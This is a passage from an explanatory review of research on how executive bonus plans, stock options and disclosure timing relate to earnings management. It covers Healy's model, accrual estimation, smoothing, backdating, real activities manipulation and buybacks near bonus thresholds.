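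The profit level at which deferral stops increasing the manager's total bonus need not be the threshold. If the manager expects $130 million next year and doesn't discount, deferral is better whenever this year's underlying profit is below $115 million. At $110 million, for example, the manager can give up a bonus on $10 million this year to earn one on $15 million more next year. If next year's profit is expected to be too low to earn a bonus, pulling profit forward can be better. With underlying profits of $90 million this year and $80 million next year, pulling $15 million forward earns a small bonus this year, while deferring profit or leaving it alone earns none. Healy predicts that managers near the cap will aim for it exactly, deferring $5 million from a year of $155 million and adding $5 million to a year of $145 million.

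An executive generally gains from widening the gap between two years' profits where the bonus schedule bends upward, as at the threshold, and from narrowing it where the schedule bends downward, as at the cap. Deferring 15 of profit from the first year to the second turns 80 and 130 into 65 and 145, which widens the gap, but turns 165 and 130 into 150 and 145, which narrows it. Bonus-seeking therefore looks the same as smoothing above the cap but the opposite below the threshold, so the years below the threshold are the most useful for testing the model.

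### Healy's evidence

Healy collected the bonus plans of 94 companies from Fortune's 1980 list of the 250 largest US industrial corporations. The data cover 1,527 company-years between 1930 and 1980, of which 447 come from plans with a cap. Outsiders can't observe discretionary accruals, so he used total accruals instead. He counted a year as above the cap if cash flow exceeded the cap, as below the threshold if reported profit fell short of it, and as in the middle otherwise.

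Under plans with a cap, accruals were lower and more often negative in years above the cap or below the threshold than in the middle years between them, as the model predicts. The evidence from plans without a cap was weaker. Accruals averaged −3.7% of assets below the threshold and −1.6% in middle years, but they were negative about equally often, in 62% and 64% of years. The pattern was among the clearest in inventory accruals, which raised profit in 80% of middle years, 69% of years above the cap and 59% of years below the threshold.

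Healy warned that his way of sorting the years could produce this pattern by itself. Suppose a large customer pays a $10 million bill in late December instead of January. Cash flow rises by $10 million, accruals fall by the same amount, and profit doesn't change. The year is then more likely to count as above the cap, and it has low accruals even if nobody shifted profits. Similarly, an honest write-off lowers both accruals and profit, which makes the year more likely to count as below the threshold.

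Healy's better test compares ten pairs of company groups. The two groups in each pair had similar cash flows, but only one had plans with a cap. When cash flow exceeded the cap, accruals were lower in the capped group in nine of the ten pairs. When cash flow did not exceed the cap, accruals were higher in the capped group, again in nine of ten. Both results fit a model in which companies defer profit in a very good year and report it in a more ordinary one. Errors in measuring accruals should affect both groups in a pair about equally, so this test is stronger evidence that the cap itself matters. However, companies choose whether to have a cap, and those that do may differ in other ways that affect their accruals. Healy checked debt, firm value and a few other characteristics and found no difference, but called this weak evidence.

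Changes in accounting method, such as a new way of depreciating machines, did not follow the pattern. Healy suggests that managers can adjust accruals every year but can't keep switching methods.

### Three further tests

*Annual bonus schemes and the manipulation of earnings* (Holthausen, Larcker and Sloan, 1995) repeated Healy's analysis with 443 firm-years of data from consulting firms, covering 1982 to 1990, using estimates of discretionary accruals instead of total accruals. Executives above the cap again appeared to defer profit, but discretionary accruals below the threshold did not differ significantly from those between the threshold and the cap.

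In the same year, Gaver, Gaver and Austin's *Additional evidence on bonus plans and income management* studied 102 firms over the 1980s, but did not test caps. It found higher discretionary accruals below the threshold than in the middle range, which is the opposite of a big bath. Executives in poor years seemed to raise profit toward its usual level, at the expense of future bonuses.

*Earnings-based bonus plans and earnings management by business-unit managers* (Guidry, Leone and Rock, 1999) examines the divisions of a single conglomerate. Division managers received bonuses based only on their own unit's profit and had no shares or long-term incentive plans, so the setting isolates the effect of the bonus unusually well. In 179 unit-years, discretionary accruals were lower below the threshold and above the cap than in the middle, as Healy predicted. However, the study covers only one company,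 and a division manager has no share price to protect and less influence over strategy than a chief executive.

Healy, Holthausen and colleagues, and Guidry and colleagues agree that executives defer profit above the cap, but smoothing would produce the same result. Holthausen and colleagues find deferral in very good years and no bath in bad ones, which fits a simple preference for steady profit about as well as it fits the bonus model. Of these studies, only Healy's and the one by Guidry and colleagues offer evidence that executives make bad years worse, and Healy's is the most vulnerable to the sorting problem.

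### Estimating discretionary accruals

The 1990s studies tried to improve on total accruals by estimating how much of them a company's business explains. The usual tool is the Jones model, which the accounting scholar Jennifer Jones introduced in 1991 in a study of companies that stood to gain from import protection. In its common form, a researcher takes all the companies in an industry and fits this regression:

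$$\frac{\text{accruals}}{\text{assets}} = a\,\frac{1}{\text{assets}} + b\,\frac{\text{change in revenue}}{\text{assets}} + c\,\frac{\text{plant and equipment}}{\text{assets}} + \text{residual}$$

Growing sales normally bring more unpaid invoices and inventory, which raise accruals. Plant and equipment bring depreciation, which lowers them. The researcher treats the residual, the part of accruals that neither explains, as discretionary. If the regression predicts accruals of −2.0% of assets for a company and the actual figure is −3.5%, the researcher attributes the difference of −1.5% to managers' choices. A modified version of the model subtracts the growth in unpaid invoices from the growth in revenue, because managers can also inflate credit sales.

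The residual also contains everything about the business that the regression leaves out. Random errors would mostly make real manipulation harder to detect, but errors related to performance can create false signs of it. Bonus studies are especially vulnerable because they sort companies by performance. Suppose no executive shifts any profit, but companies in trouble write off more unsold stock and unpaid bills than the regression predicts from their growth and plant. Companies below the threshold would then have negative residuals, and the researcher would report a big bath.

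A model that tries to detect earnings manipulation has to remove the effects of business fundamentals, which are large. *Earnings Quality* (Dichev, Graham and colleagues, 2013) surveyed 169 finance chiefs of public companies, who attributed about half of the quality of reported earnings to factors outside managers' discretion. Dechow and colleagues recommend checking whether unusual accruals later reverse. This would help, although accruals based on honest but mistaken estimates also reverse.

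*Reexamining and Refining Bonus-Induced Earnings Management* (Ma and Olson, 2026) points to two further problems with these comparisons. Because the model measures each company against its industry, the sign of the residual can be wrong. If most companies in an industry inflate profit by 3% of assets and one inflates it by 1%, that company gets a negative residual and appears to understate profit. Also, Healy's theory predicts that executives manipulate profit in every zone, so no zone provides an unmanipulated baseline. Lower accruals below the threshold could mean that executives there push profit down, or that those in the middle zone push it up.

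### Evidence from the tax account

Ma and Olson avoid estimating normal accruals by looking at a single expense, income tax. US companies must give their best estimate of the full year's tax rate in each quarterly report, and tax is one of the last accounts they close before announcing annual profit. The method compares the rate a company estimates after the third quarter with the rate it finally reports, and does not involve any change in tax law.

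Say a company earns $100 million before tax and estimates in the third quarter that its tax rate will be 30%. Without a late adjustment, its after-tax profit would be $70 million. If the bonus threshold is $71 million, a final rate of 29% lets the executive reach it. Ma and Olson call the $70 million pre-managed earnings, and ask whether its distance from the bonus goals predicts how the tax rate changes.

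The sample comes from the proxy statements of large US companies for 2010 to 2017 and contains 948 company-years in which the chief executive's bonus depended on after-tax profit under standard accounting rules. A late change in tax expense can't affect a bonus based on pre-tax profit. The period ends before the US tax reform of late 2017 could distort the estimates.

Companies that missed the threshold raised their tax rates in the fourth quarter, and the further they fell short, the more they raised them. In a separate analysis of these companies, falling short by one more standard deviation was associated with a tax rate about 2.6 percentage points higher. The 1995 studies did not find this bath. In the middle range, companies cut their tax rates on average, which raised profit. Above the cap, Ma and Olson found no sign of deferral. Their results differ from those of Holthausen and colleagues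 at both ends of the schedule.

Part of the explanation may be that many modern plans pay a lump sum as soon as profit reaches the threshold, whereas the bonus in Healy's formula starts from zero there and rises gradually. Ma and Olson found such a lump sum in 71% of the plans whose payout schedules they could read. Averaged over all of these plans, reaching the threshold paid 28.7% of the target bonus.

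In the two-year example, with underlying profits of $90 million and $130 million, a manager under Healy's formula earns $900,000 in total by deferring profit and $400,000 by pulling it forward. If the plan also pays a lump sum of $600,000 in any year that reaches the threshold, deferring earns $1.5 million, including one lump sum, while pulling $10 million or more forward earns $1.6 million, including two. Any lump sum above $500,000 makes pulling profit forward the better choice. But with underlying profits of $80 million and $130 million, the manager still can't reach the threshold in the first year and still gains by deferring. A jump in the schedule therefore leads executives just below the threshold to inflate reported profit and those far below it to reduce it further.

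Ma and Olson's findings fit this. In the middle range, only companies with a jump in their plans cut their tax rates by a statistically significant amount. The effect was strongest where pre-managed earnings fell short of the threshold, much weaker between the threshold and the target, and absent above the target. Other researchers have found that reported results cluster just above pay targets, which is also consistent with this.

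However, the contrast within the middle range results partly from how Ma and Olson classify companies. They place a company with pre-managed earnings below the threshold in this range only if its final profit reached the threshold. Since both figures start from the same pre-tax profit, these companies must have cut their tax rates. The broader finding, that companies in the middle range as a whole raised profit, still held when Ma and Olson removed these companies.

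The evidence of a bath also has a weakness. A company in a bad year may honestly conclude that it won't earn enough in future to use tax deductions it had counted on, which raises its tax expense. Ma and Olson argue that unexpected events add noise to their measure without biasing it, but bad news of this kind is more likely at companies that miss their thresholds. However, the pattern was stronger in companies that misstated their tax accounts, as one would expect if it reflected manipulation. Only about 2.5% of the sample had such misstatements, so this check depends on roughly two dozen company-years.

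Together with the earlier studies, this is reasonable evidence that bonus thresholds affect when companies report profit. The evidence that caps do so is weaker than it looked in the 1990s, because the newest data show no deferral at caps and smoothing could explain the older results.

### Smoothing for other reasons

Executives have reasons besides bonuses to prefer steady profit. Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005), in *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, surveyed finance executives at 401 companies and interviewed 20. If cash flows stayed the same, 96.9% would prefer smooth earnings to bumpy ones, and 78% would sacrifice some long-term value to get them. Their reasons mostly concerned investors. About 89% thought investors see smoother earnings as less risky, and about 80% thought smoother earnings make future earnings easier to predict. Two thirds also mentioned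 reassuring customers and suppliers.

One interviewee described an unexpected gain of $400 million from the sale of a company. The firm bought financial contracts that let it report $40 million in each of ten quarters instead of the whole gain at once. It therefore spent cash to make its reported profit steadier. This loss is more direct than the one in the two-year example, where the immediate cost to shareholders is the extra $300,000 in bonuses.

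Bonuses ranked low among the executives' reasons for smoothing earnings or meeting benchmarks such as analysts' forecasts. On balance, they disagreed that smoother earnings would increase their bonus, and they split about evenly on whether bonuses are a reason to meet benchmarks. Some explained that the internal target for the bonus is usually higher than the forecast, so a company can meet the forecast without triggering a payout.

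This evidence suggests that not every accounting adjustment is bonus-seeking, but it has limits. Only about 10% of the executives Graham and colleagues approached responded, and they did so soon after the Enron scandal. Executives may also find it easier to admit to pleasing investors than to enriching themselves. And bonuses could rank low as a general motive but still have a strong effect in years when profit is close to a threshold.

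*A Theory of Income and Dividend Smoothing Based on Incumbency Rents* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1995) explains smoothing by managers' wish to keep their jobs and avoid interference. Its other main assumption is that recent performance counts for more than older performance when someone judges a company's future. A manager therefore gains little by reporting all the profit from a good year, because that year will count for much less by the time bad news arrives. In a bad year, the manager's job is at risk now, which is a reason to report some future profit early even though this lowers reported profit later.

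In a simplified example with invented numbers, a board scores a manager by adding two thirds of this year's profit to one third of last year's, and dismisses the manager if the score falls below 100. The manager can shift up to $15 million of profit between years, and profit in the year before the example begins was 100.

- **A good year, then a bad one.** Profits of 130 and 80 give a score of 96.7 in the second year, and the manager loses the job. If the manager defers 15, the reported figures are 115 and 95, and the second year's score is 101.7. The first year's score is still a safe 110.
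- **A bad year, then a good one.** Profits of 85 and 130 give a score of 90 in the first year, so the manager never reaches the second. Pulling 15 forward gives a report of 100 and a score of exactly 100, which is just enough.

The manager smooths profit in both cases, although the example contains no bonus. Taking a big bath in the bad year would get the manager fired, which may help explain why Gaver, Gaver and Austin found executives raising profit below the threshold. An executive whose job is secure can safely write off a bad year, but one close to dismissal cannot, so a sample that mixes the two could show executives raising profit, lowering it, or doing neither on average. Demers and Wang (2009) built a model of accruals around career concerns after noticing that research emphasized pay contracts, while executives in the 2005 survey cared more about their job prospects.

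Managing expectations can also reduce what a company produces. In Acharya and Lambrecht's *A Theory of Income Smoothing When Insiders Know More Than Outsiders*, insiders report the income that outsiders expect, because a surprise might lead shareholders to intervene. They also limit production and effort to avoid a very good year, which would raise expectations for every later year. They hold back more when they own less of the company. In this model, smoothing can reduce a company's value even when its accruals look normal.

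### Can smoothing be useful?

Managers can also smooth profits to inform investors, since they usually know more than investors about which gains and losses will last. Suppose a storm closes a factory for a month and costs $10 million, and the manager knows the loss won't recur. An accounting estimate that spreads the loss over several years would give investors a better idea of the company's normal profit than a sudden drop would. If the $10 million loss instead came from customers leaving for a competitor, the same adjustment would hide the start of a decline.

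Smoothing can convey information about future profit or hide risk. The reported figures look equally smooth either way, so telling the two apart requires later results. If smoothing conveys information, current profit should predict future profit better at companies that smooth more. CPA Practice Advisor (2019) reports that a study by Shu and Thomas found this link weakens as managers hold more stock options. Options gain value from risk because the holder profits from a rise in the share price and can ignore a fall. Shu and Thomas interpret the result as a sign that managers with many options use smoothing to hide how much risk they are taking. Whether smoothing informs or misleads investors can therefore depend partly on how a company pays its managers.

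The finance executives' answers only partly support the information argument. Most said that smooth earnings are easier to predict, but the survey found no significant evidence that they smooth them to communicate the company's true performance. Smooth earnings may be easy to predict simply because managers will keep smoothing them.

### Separating the schedule from the measure

Both the shape of a bonus plan's payout schedule and what the plan measures can give executives reasons to adjust profit. Changing only the schedule in the two-year example shows how much its shape contributes. Suppose the bonus is 2% of the difference between profit and $100 million, with no cap, and a shortfall reduces later bonuses. Underlying profits of $80 million and $130 million then produce total bonuses of $0.2 million, and profits of $165 million and $130 million produce $1.9 million, however the manager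 divides the profits between the years. The manager gains nothing from shifting profit except the small advantage of being paid sooner.

A linear bonus achieves this only if the adjustments reverse while the executive is still in the plan. An executive who pulls $15 million forward and then leaves keeps the extra $300,000, and the reversal reduces profits under a successor. Removing only the cap would leave the bend at the threshold, where executives would still have a reason to take a bath. A linear bonus also doesn't stop executives from smoothing profits to avoid dismissal, because dismissal also depends on a threshold.

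The profit measure in a bonus plan determines which adjustments can change the bonus. In just over half of Healy's company-years, the plan used profit before tax, so tax accounting choices could not affect the bonus. This may explain why earlier researchers found no relation between bonus plans and the way companies recorded an investment tax credit. For the same reason, Ma and Olson could look for late tax adjustments only under plans that used after-tax profit.

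Boards often adjust the profit figure before they calculate bonuses. *Direct Evidence on Earnings Used in Executive Compensation Performance Measurement* (2018) found that these adjustments remove the less persistent items, which leaves a steadier figure than officially reported profit. This protects executives from one-off losses they didn't cause, but it can also give them a new way to shift profits. Suppose a company writes down a machine by $10 million and the bonus plan excludes the write-down as a one-off. Depreciation is then $2 million lower in each of the next five years, which raises the profit used for bonuses by a total of $10 million without any real improvement. Because the plan counts the lower depreciation but not the write-down, the executive gains even under a perfectly linear bonus schedule.

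Pay in shares also separates the two causes, because a share has no threshold or cap and its value to the executive rises one for one with the price. *CEO incentives and earnings management* (Bergstresser and Philippon, 2002) found that companies used more discretionary accruals where the chief executive's pay depended more closely on the value of shares and options. In years of high accruals, chief executives also exercised unusually large numbers of options, and they and other insiders sold large quantities of shares. Options do have a bend in their payoff, so this isn't a pure test of the measure. But the timing of the sales suggests a motive that changing the bonus schedule wouldn't remove, since an executive who sells while reported profit is high avoids the fall when the accruals reverse.

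This may also be why Ma and Olson found no deferral above the cap. Among companies above it, those whose chief executives had more wealth tied to the share price tended to cut their tax rates late in the year, which raised profit without increasing the bonus. The relation was only marginally significant. If it is real, the cap gave these executives a reason to defer profit while their shares gave them a reason to report more, and a researcher who looked only at the bonus plan could wrongly conclude that they were indifferent to the cap.

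## How do executives time disclosures and switch between methods?

An executive who receives shares or options can gain from a share price that is unusually low or high for only a few weeks. The executive can create such a price by timing disclosures to investors, without changing the accounts or the business.

### News around option grants

A stock option is the right to buy a share later at a fixed price, called the exercise price. Companies usually set it at the market price on the day they grant the option, so the executive gains if the share price is low that day and rises afterward. Suppose a company's shares trade at $50, and its chief executive knows bad news that will lower the price by $2 and good news that will raise it by $2. The exercise price will be $48 if the bad news comes out before the grant and the good news after it, or $52 if the order is reversed. Either way, the share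 price ends at $50 and investors have learned the same facts.

David Aboody and Ron Kasznik estimated that each dollar off the exercise price adds about 68 cents to the value of an option (reported in Buell 1999). The gain is less than a dollar because the executive may never exercise the option. For an average grant of 65,000 options, each dollar off is worth $44,200, so the $4 difference in the example is worth about $177,000.

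*Good Timing* (Yermack, 1997) examined 620 option awards to chief executives of Fortune 500 companies between 1992 and 1994. The shares performed normally before the awards and then beat the market by more than 2% over the next 50 trading days, according to *On the timing of CEO stock option awards* (Lie, 2004). Yermack concluded that executives were influencing the timing of the awards, rather than the timing of the news, so that the awards came shortly before good news. He pointed out in a 1995 draft that the awards stayed secret for many months, which counts against the explanation that investors were welcoming the awards themselves.

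Aboody and Kasznik studied 2,039 awards made between 1992 and 1996 at 572 companies that scheduled them for the same time each year. Executives at these companies could change only the timing of the news. According to Lie, the average abnormal return (the return beyond what general market movements would predict) was almost 2% in the 30 days after these awards, with no significant change before them. Companies were more likely to release bad news before the award date and delay good news until after it. Kasznik suggested scheduling awards just after quarterly earnings announcements, when executives have less news left to time.

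More recent work by Daines, McQueen and Schonlau also found negative earnings guidance before scheduled grants and positive guidance after them, according to *Strategic News Releases in Equity Vesting Months* (Edmans, Goncalves-Pinto and colleagues, 2018). Executives may adjust the tone of news as well as its date. *CEO Stock Option Timing and the Positivity of Information Releases*, from the University of South Carolina, found less positive language in press releases during the six weeks before a grant, especially at companies that underpaid their chief executive.

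### Backdating

Lie proposed another explanation for part of the price pattern, a practice that became known as backdating. A company could look back over recent weeks and record the grant as if it had been made on the day with the lowest share price. If a board committee approves 65,000 options on June 30, when the share price is $50, but dates them May 10, when it was $40, the executive starts with a paper gain of $650,000. The price will seem to have fallen before the grant and risen after it, although nobody timed any news.

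Lie's data cover 5,977 awards from 1992 to 2002. Around the 1,668 awards he could identify as unscheduled, the average abnormal return was about −3% over the 30 trading days before the award and almost +4% over the 30 days after it. Around the 1,426 scheduled awards, the figures were roughly −1% and +1%.

To separate backdating from foresight, Lie looked at the part of each return that came from broad market movements. An executive may know that the company is about to announce good news, but can hardly know that the whole stock market is about to rise. Yet market-driven returns were also unusually low just before unscheduled awards and unusually high just after them, compared with random dates for the same companies. Lie found no significant effect for awards made within a day of the anniversary of the previous year's award, which left almost no choice of date.

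Unless executives can forecast the market a few days ahead, companies must have set at least some of these dates retroactively. Lie's results do not show how much of the price pattern comes from backdating, but it could be all of it, which weakens Yermack's evidence that executives received awards ahead of good news. The problem also affects the awards that Aboody and Kasznik counted as scheduled, because they included any award within a week of the anniversary, and Lie found traces of the market effect in awards with that much leeway. Picking a date with a low price afterward would also make bad news seem to cluster before awards, because low prices tend to follow bad news.

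Executives can time an announcement without saying anything false, and Kasznik called the law on such timing "a gray area". Backdating, by contrast, puts a false date on a grant to conceal a discount. Accounting rules at the time required companies to record an expense for options granted below the market price, so a company that hid the discount overstated its profit. Lie thought backdating seemed fraudulent, although the option plans he had read did not explicitly forbid it. A pessimistic forecast before a grant could be either timing or falsehood, depending on whether the executive believes it.

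None of these researchers measured the total harm to shareholders. The price pattern grew stronger over the decade, even after Yermack drew attention to it. Since August 2002, US companies have had to report grants to executives within two business days, which leaves little time to pick an earlier date with a low price.

### News in the months when shares vest

An executive who is about to sell shares wants a high price. Shares and options granted as pay usually vest on dates fixed in advance, after which the executive can sell the shares or exercise the options. Edmans and colleagues used these dates to test whether planned sales affect the release of news. Boards set vesting dates about three years ahead on average, when they could hardly know which months would bring good news. Comparing news with actual sales would prove little, because an executive might sell in response to good news.

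The study matched the vesting schedules of US chief executives with 337,547 news releases. In months when vesting was likely to lead to a sale, companies released 0.57 more discretionary news items, such as product announcements, an increase of 20% of the monthly average. The increase came from positive news. Items whose dates are harder to move, such as earnings announcements, did not increase. Discretionary releases fell in the months just before and after vesting, which suggests that executives were moving news from one month to another.

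The 20% figure applies to months in which vesting leads to a sale. Vesting raised the chance of a sale that month by only about 11 percentage points, so the estimate implies about 0.06 extra items in an average vesting month, or 2%. The increase could also be seasonal, since grants often vest on their anniversaries and a company's busy season could fall in the same month every year. This is less likely because Edmans and colleagues found no effect in months when the only options to vest had an exercise price above the market price, which gave the executive nothing worth selling.

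A discretionary news item in a vesting month produced an abnormal return of 0.40% over 16 days, which shrank to 0.25% over 31 days. The median delay between such a release and the chief executive's next sale was five days. A 0.40% return is worth $21,040 on the $5.26 million of shares and options that vest for an average chief executive each year. Edmans and colleagues note that the timing is legal and do not consider it a major conflict between executives and shareholders. The main losers are people who traded or made decisions before delayed news came out, while others gain when executives release news earlier. The study did not measure the net effect.

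The kind of news executives prefer to release also depends on whether they plan to sell or keep the shares. *Voluntary disclosures and the exercise of CEO stock options* reports that companies released more good news before chief executives exercised options to sell the shares, and more bad news before they exercised options and kept the shares. A lower share price can reduce the tax due at exercise, which may explain the bad news. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US law on corporate reporting, generally reduced this behavior but did not end it.

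### From accounting choices to real cuts

Sarbanes-Oxley became law in July 2002, after accounting scandals at companies such as Enron and WorldCom. It requires chief executives and finance chiefs to certify their company's accounts. Because the law made accounting manipulation riskier, researchers could examine whether executives stopped managing profit or switched to another way of doing it.

The main alternative is real activities manipulation, which means changing the business itself to report a different profit. Suppose a company is heading for a profit of $97 million, and the bonus threshold is $100 million. The manager could add $3 million through optimistic accruals, which would reverse next year, or cancel $3 million of research that would have brought in $4.5 million next year. Companies generally record research as an expense when they do it, so the cut raises this year's profit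 by the full $3 million. The table shows the results in millions of dollars, ignoring tax and interest.

| Method | Profit this year | Profit next year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No manipulation | 97 | 105 | 202 |
| Optimistic accruals | 100 | 102 | 202 |
| Research cut | 100 | 100.5 | 200.5 |

Both methods reach the threshold, but only the research cut lowers total profit, by $1.5 million. The cut is also harder to detect, because an auditor can question an accounting estimate but has little reason to object to a smaller research budget. In the 2005 survey by Graham and colleagues, 80% of finance executives said they would cut spending on items such as research, advertising and maintenance to meet an earnings target. Just over 55% said they would delay a new project, even if this meant losing a little value.

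Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008), in *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes Oxley Periods*, compared the two methods before and after the law, using 87,217 firm-years from 8,157 companies between 1987 and 2005. Accrual manipulation rose steadily until 2002 and then fell significantly, while real manipulation declined before the law and rose significantly after it. After the law, companies that had only just matched last year's profit, met analysts' forecasts or avoided a loss used less accrual manipulation and more real manipulation than similar companies had before it.

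The study also found that companies used fewer profit-raising accruals when executives received more new options, and more of them when executives held more unexercised options. This is consistent with executives wanting a low share price when they receive options and a high one later.

The shift after 2002 is the most direct evidence that executives redirect their gaming when one method becomes riskier. A regulator who tracked only accruals would have missed the shift and concluded that the law had worked. But the study has no comparison group of companies not subject to the law, and much else changed around 2002. The scandals alone could have made executives more cautious, and a weak economy gave companies legitimate reasons to cut budgets. Researchers also have to estimate what a company would normally have spent, which is as uncertain as estimating normal accruals.

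Pincus, Wu and Hwang (2020) re-examined these results in *Did Accrual Earnings Management Decline and Real Earnings Management Increase Post-SOX?* and had mixed success replicating the original study. They supported many of its conclusions, but found that the trends depended on some research design choices and that substitution between the two methods weakened after the law.

Cohen and colleagues describe real manipulation as more costly to shareholders than accrual manipulation, but they did not measure whether total harm rose or fell. In the example, replacing all the accruals with research cuts would raise the lost profit from zero to $1.5 million. But if the law stopped most accrual manipulation and executives replaced only a little of it with real cuts, shareholders could be better off, because misleading accounts also harm them.

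In *Evidence on the Trade-Off between Real Activities Manipulation and Accrual-Based Earnings Management*, Zang (2012) found that managers choose between the methods by weighing the drawbacks of each. For example, a strict auditor makes accruals harder to manipulate, while cutting research does more harm to a company that is falling behind its competitors. Managers have to make real cuts during the year, but they can still adjust accruals after it ends, once they know what the cuts achieved. If the research cut had raised profit by only $2 million, the manager could have added the last million through accruals. Zang found that managers do adjust accruals according to how much real manipulation they have done. According to her university's summary (HKUST, 2013), suspect companies that use little of one method tend to use more of the other.

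Some of this pattern would appear even if costs did not matter, since a manager who has already reached the goal has no reason to manipulate further. Zang's results support the view that managers treat the two methods as substitutes. They don't show that blocking one method would shift all manipulation to the other, or how much the combination costs shareholders.

### Buybacks near a bonus threshold

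Executives can game some bonus formulas by exploiting the arithmetic. Earnings per share is profit divided by the number of shares, so a company can raise it by buying back its own shares. Suppose a company under the earlier bonus plan, with its threshold of $1.80 per share, is heading for a profit of $178 million on 100 million shares, or $1.78 per share. At the start of the year it buys 2 million shares at $30 each, which costs $60 million and perhaps $1.2 million in lost interest. Profit falls to $176.8 million, but with only 98 million shares, earnings per share rise to just over $1.80, and the executive receives $250,000 for reaching the threshold.

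Cheng, Harford and Zhang (2015), in *Bonus-Driven Repurchases*, collected the bonus plans of 1,423 US companies for 1993 to 2007. The chief executive's bonus depended on earnings per share in about half of the 12,476 firm-years. Companies bought back shares in 52% of these firm-years, compared with 41% of those in which the bonus depended on other measures.

Only about 400 firm-years had a published threshold. For these, the study estimated what earnings per share would have been without buybacks. When that figure was less than 15% below the threshold, companies bought back shares in 75% of cases, compared with 60% otherwise. Buybacks were associated with bonuses about 34% higher under plans based on earnings per share, but with no significant difference under other plans.

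Cheng and colleagues still found the relation with the threshold when they accounted for missed growth expectations and compared only companies close to the threshold on either side. These checks matter because disappointing earnings could also lead companies to buy back shares to please investors, who watch earnings per share too. They also found that buybacks and accruals tended to occur in different years or at different companies, which is some evidence that the two methods are substitutes.

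A buyback returns cash to shareholders, so it isn't necessarily wasteful. Cheng and colleagues looked for signs of harm in share returns over the three years after a buyback. Companies that bought back shares had abnormal returns of about 5.4% a year when the bonus did not depend on earnings per share, and almost none when it did. This fits the idea that executives made some buybacks for the bonus and not because the shares were cheap. However, the overall effect on shareholders is unknown. The companies with bonuses tied to earnings per share lacked a gain rather than showing a loss, and the estimates are so imprecise that the difference between the two groups could be due to chance.

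Boards could remove this incentive by adjusting earnings per share for buybacks, but they rarely said they would. Of 6,125 company filings that described bonuses based on earnings per share, 30 discussed the effect of buybacks and only seven said the board might adjust for it. Some boards may not have noticed the problem. Others may have accepted it because the measure otherwise encourages good investment decisions.

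### Leaving costs out of the profit figure

Boards can also prevent some manipulation by excluding certain costs from the bonus measure. If the bonus depends on revenue, or on profit before research costs, canceling research no longer increases the bonus. *Cost Shielding in Executive Bonus Plans* (Bloomfield, Gipper and colleagues, 2019) calls such exclusions cost shielding. In its data on 8,009 US firm-years between 2006 and 2017, more than 40% of bonus plans did not use bottom-line profit, and cost shielding increased over the period.

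Excluding costs from a performance measure to prevent underinvestment can reward overinvestment. A common measure is EBITDA, which is earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization. Suppose a company borrows $100 million to buy machines that add $12 million a year to EBITDA. If interest is $6 million and depreciation is $10 million, the purchase lowers pre-tax profit by $4 million a year, but an executive whose bonus depends on EBITDA would still gain from it.

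Bloomfield and colleagues found evidence that boards have good reasons for these exclusions. Boards tended to leave out costs that fluctuated a lot, came before the benefits they produced, or resulted from a previous executive's decisions. New chief executives had more cost shielding, including those who took over after a predecessor's unexpected death or illness. Many of these patterns were stronger where more directors had financial expertise. The study does not rule out that some executives obtain exclusions for their own benefit, and it did not measure whether overinvestment replaced other forms of gaming.

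*Direct Evidence on Earnings Used in Executive Compensation Performance Measurement* covers 580 companies between 2008 and 2014. The median adjustment raised the profit figure used for pay above officially reported profit by 1.5% to 2.9% of total assets, or $150 million to $290 million for a company with $10 billion in assets. Because the adjusted figures had similar properties at companies with strong and weak governance, the paper considers self-serving behavior by executives an unlikely explanation.

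Excluding costs from profit does not necessarily raise an executive's pay, because the board can raise the target to match. But the bonus still gives the executive no reason to control the excluded costs. If the board sets a profit target of $500 million before restructuring costs, and restructuring then costs $50 million more than planned, the bonus stays the same and shareholders bear the extra cost.

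## Does adding measures to executive pay reduce gaming?

Sarbanes-Oxley made manipulation riskier. A board can instead reduce the reward for manipulating profit by adding other measures to the pay formula, so that less of an executive's pay depends on profit. In theory, this can reduce gaming or spread it across the measures, depending on whether they have separate weaknesses and how hard each one is to exploit. Researchers can study what happens in practice by looking for an unusual number of results just above the goals in pay contracts, which is one sign of gaming that outsiders can see.

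### Results just above the goal

Benjamin Bennett, Carr Bettis, Radhakrishnan Gopalan and Todd Milbourn looked for this sign in *Compensation goals and firm performance* (2016, published in a journal in 2017). They subtracted each goal from the result the company reported and sorted the differences into narrow bins, with an edge at exactly zero. If nobody manages results, a company with a goal of $2.00 per share should report $1.99 about as often as $2.01, so the counts should change smoothly across zero. The test fits one curve to the bins below zero and another to the bins above. If the curves show a large upward jump at zero, more companies narrowly met their goals than would be expected if nobody managed results.

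The data cover 5,810 grants of cash, shares or options to chief executives at 974 large US companies between 2006 and 2012. All the grants depended on accounting goals such as earnings per share, sales or operating income. The curves did not meet at the target, and a gap that large would arise by chance about 1% of the time. A similar gap appeared at the threshold.

Bennett and colleagues studied how companies reach their goals by comparing those in the first bin above a target or threshold with those in the two bins below it. The bins for earnings per share are three or four cents wide. The number of companies in each bin also shows how unevenly they fall on either side of a goal.

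| Type of goal | Companies in the first bin above | Average per bin in the two bins below |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings per share | 239 | 133 |
| Sales | 171 | 116 |
| Profit | 129 | 114 |

The asymmetry is largest for earnings per share, the only type of goal with a statistically significant gap in the curve test. In a summary of the journal version, *Compensation Goals and Firm Performance*, Gopalan reports clustering for profit goals too but none for sales goals, and suggests that a sales shortfall is harder to make up.

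Companies just above their goals for earnings per share had abnormal accruals about 0.9% of assets higher than companies just below. Their research spending also grew less, by about 0.1% of assets, though this difference is only marginally significant. For a company with $10 billion in assets, these differences come to $90 million and $10 million. Companies just above their profit goals held back selling and administrative costs by about 0.6% of assets. Companies just above their goals for earnings per share bought back fewer shares than those just below, which is surprising given the earlier evidence that companies use buybacks to reach bonus thresholds.

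Bennett and colleagues caution that these comparisons do not establish causes, because companies choose their goals and may act deliberately to meet them. Honest effort could also produce some of the clustering, since an executive who is one cent short may work harder. The researchers found no clustering at goals that depend on a company's rank among its peers, whose results come out only after the year ends. The clustering is therefore unlikely to be a quirk of the test. Extra effort remains a possible explanation, because executives can't aim either effort or manipulation at a goal they don't know.

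The clustering was stronger when pay depended on a single goal. The gap was significant for single-goal grants, but the test detected none for grants with several goals. Gopalan therefore advises boards to use several measures. The evidence for this advice is weaker than it looks, for three reasons.

Only about 22% of the grants had several goals, so a gap of the same size would be harder to detect among them. The researchers also compared the two groups by drawing 1,000 random samples from each, and reported a highly significant difference. But drawing more samples increases the significance of such a comparison without adding any data.

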